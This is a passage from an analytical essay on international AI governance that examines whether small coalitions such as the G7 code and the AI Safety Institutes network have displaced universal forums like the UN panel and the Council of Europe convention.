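The text requires so little that the burden of complying can't easily explain why Google and Meta didn't sign. Both had accepted another undemanding pledge, the White House accord, only six weeks earlier. Pressure from Washington isn't an obvious explanation either, since Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the text. Whatever the reason, open entry and mild terms were not enough to bring in two of the largest developers.

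Fewer governments have supported texts with more specific commitments. According to CSIS, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the general declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the French summit in 2025. The September statement had 22 signatories, and six governments signed the Paris call. This roughly fits the expected trade-off between breadth and depth, but the comparison is not fair. The Paris call was new and came from a small meeting, and four of its six governments had already signed the September statement. The September statement also calls for tougher rules than the Paris call does, but it gives its signatories less to do themselves.

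Anyone may endorse the Paris call, but Macron decided whom to invite to the meeting that adopted it. The call promises a framework for evaluating models, which could still become an open standard if governments such as Sierra Leone's can help draft it.

### Whether small groups have displaced wider ones

If small groups weaken support for universal rules, their members should become less active in wider forums after the groups form. The G7 published its code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brings together government bodies that test AI models, began in November 2024. Its ten founders were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

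The table compares wider forums before and after the network's launch. The Council of Europe's convention binds the countries that ratify it. Countries outside Europe can sign it, but it is not universal.

| Wider forum | Before November 2024 | After November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Adopted one AI resolution led by the United States and one led by China, both without a vote | Created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI without a vote; appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2 |
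| Council of Europe convention on AI | Ten signatories on the first day, including the United States, Britain and the EU | Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in early 2025 |
| Summit declarations | 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley in 2023 | 61 countries and blocs in Paris in 2025; nearly 90 in New Delhi in 2026 |

Votes and proposals are more informative than attendance at the UN dialogue, because every member state has a seat there and the panel's 40 experts don't represent governments. They provide evidence against displacement. The UN created two new processes after the network was formed. Canada and Japan, both founders of the network, signed the Council of Europe convention within three months of the network's launch. At least five of the ten founders (Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU) supported the September statement calling for a UN institution. Members satisfied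 with their small group, like the voters in Levy's model, would have had no reason to support it.

The United States turned against the wider forums under President Trump. In 2024, under President Biden, it led a UN resolution, signed the Council of Europe convention and hosted the network's first meeting. Under Trump, it refused to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported. In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the UN panel. In September, Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

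The United States belonged to the G7 and the network under both presidents, so membership can't explain why its behaviour changed. Other members of the same groups kept supporting wider forums. The change of administration is a better explanation. American hostility to UN oversight was also clear more than a year before Hassabis and Altman published their plans. There is little sign that the Trump administration put more effort into small groups, as we would expect if it were choosing them over universal ones. In June 2025 it took the word "safety" out of the name of its AI institute, and the network dropped the word that December, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

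This comparison relies on the United States alone, which has more to gain from exclusion than any other member because its companies lead the market. Under Krishna's model, the United States would be the first to lose interest in wider rules. But American companies already had a large advantage in 2024, when the Biden administration was proposing resolutions at the UN.

The effect of rivalry between the United States and China is harder to isolate because the rivalry was intense throughout the period. The two countries still cooperated at times. Both signed the Bletchley declaration a year after the first major chip controls, and in 2024 each co-sponsored the other's UN resolution. China also signed the 2025 Paris declaration, which the United States refused to sign. The rivalry probably explains why the network never included China and why Amodei wanted to leave China out, so it may have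 shaped the small groups as much as the wider ones.

Governments could keep signing universal texts but do the substantive work elsewhere, a form of displacement that counting signatures could miss. The UN panel's September report recommended limiting the tools that AI agents can use, recording their activity and building ways to cut them off. The panel can advise governments but has no power to inspect a model. The network's members have run joint tests of models, and the Paris call relies on the network to make test methods comparable and available to countries in other regions. No UN body was testing frontier models before 2024, so the network didn't take that work from the UN. The network could still give governments a reason not to pay for a UN body to test models.
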